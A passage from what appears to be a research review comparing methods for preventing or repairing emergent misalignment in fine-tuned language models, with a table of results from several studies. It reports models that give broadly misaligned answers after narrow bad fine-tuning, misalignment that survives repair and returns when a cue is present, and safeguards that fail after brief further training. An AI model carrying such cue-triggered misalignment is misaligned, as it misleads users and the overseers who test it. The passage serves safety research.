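That remaining rate is about one answer in 240, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The repair therefore worked well beyond ordinary conversation, but it took more data than causing the damage had. OpenAI's result with 200 examples doesn't show how thorough the smaller repair was, because a model can pass ordinary questions and still give misaligned answers when a cue is present.

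Researchers could also use further training to check for the kind of hidden traces that Huang and colleagues found. They could train a repaired model and an undamaged one on the same small amount of bad advice, then test both with and without cues.

Prevention may be just as fragile. A KL penalty can keep a model from becoming broadly misaligned during fine-tuning, but Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and colleagues that the model becomes broadly misaligned after very little further training without the penalty.

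### Comparing the methods

Except where it names another model, the table gives Kaczér and colleagues' averages for general misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B, which was 18.8% without a safeguard.

| Method | Access needed | Main models tested | Effect on unwanted behaviour | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in good examples | Training data | Qwen2.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 2.2%, or 1.0% with selected examples; cues can bring it back | Little |
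| Sample selection | Gradients | Qwen and LLaMA, 4–8 billion parameters | Harmful answers 6.0% against 16.6% (Qwen3-4B) | 0.8–1.9 points more for the safest selection |
| Inoculation prompting | Training data | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen2.5 | 11.5%; about 20% to 3% on GPT-4.1-mini; cues can bring it back | Little, but can suppress wanted traits |
| KL penalty | Training loss | Qwen2.5 | 1.6%; fails after brief training without it | Severe on swapped arithmetic |
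| Adaptive penalty | Training loss, and activations or a judge | Five models, 3–8 billion parameters | Harmful answers 1.7–9.1% against 96–97% | Reported as small |
| Blocking persona directions in weight updates | Weights | Qwen2.5-14B | 26.6% against 26.7% | Unclear |
| Concept ablation | Activations and an SAE | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Mistral-Small-24B | About a tenfold reduction | Varies with the task |
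| Preventative steering | Activations | Qwen2.5 | 0.8% | Blocks reinforcement learning |
| Inoculation adapter | Weights | Five families, 7–70 billion parameters | Strong suppression, few triggers found | Loses some of the wanted trait |
| Benign retraining | Training data | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Near zero; 0.41% with a cue after 10,000 examples | Not reported |

Inoculation prompting looks weak in the 7-billion-parameter model, but Kaczér and colleagues found it effective in the 32-billion-parameter version. The method depends on the model following an instruction to misbehave, which a larger model may do more fully.

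Rankings of the methods also depend on who runs the trial. Kaczér and colleagues, Riché and colleagues, Goel and colleagues, and the self-report paper each found their own method best overall. Riché and colleagues say, however, that their confidence intervals are too wide to establish how much better the adapters are.

The results of the two broadest comparisons differ most on KL penalties, which worked well against misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' trial but came last across Riché and colleagues' nine trials. Riché and colleagues wanted the model to generalise a good trait, such as answering in French, to new subjects without also generalising a bad one. They applied the penalty to neutral prompts, where it suppressed both traits because it penalised any change in the model's answers. Kaczér and colleagues' trial didn't require any trait to carry over to new subjects, so limiting all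 generalisation was not a disadvantage.
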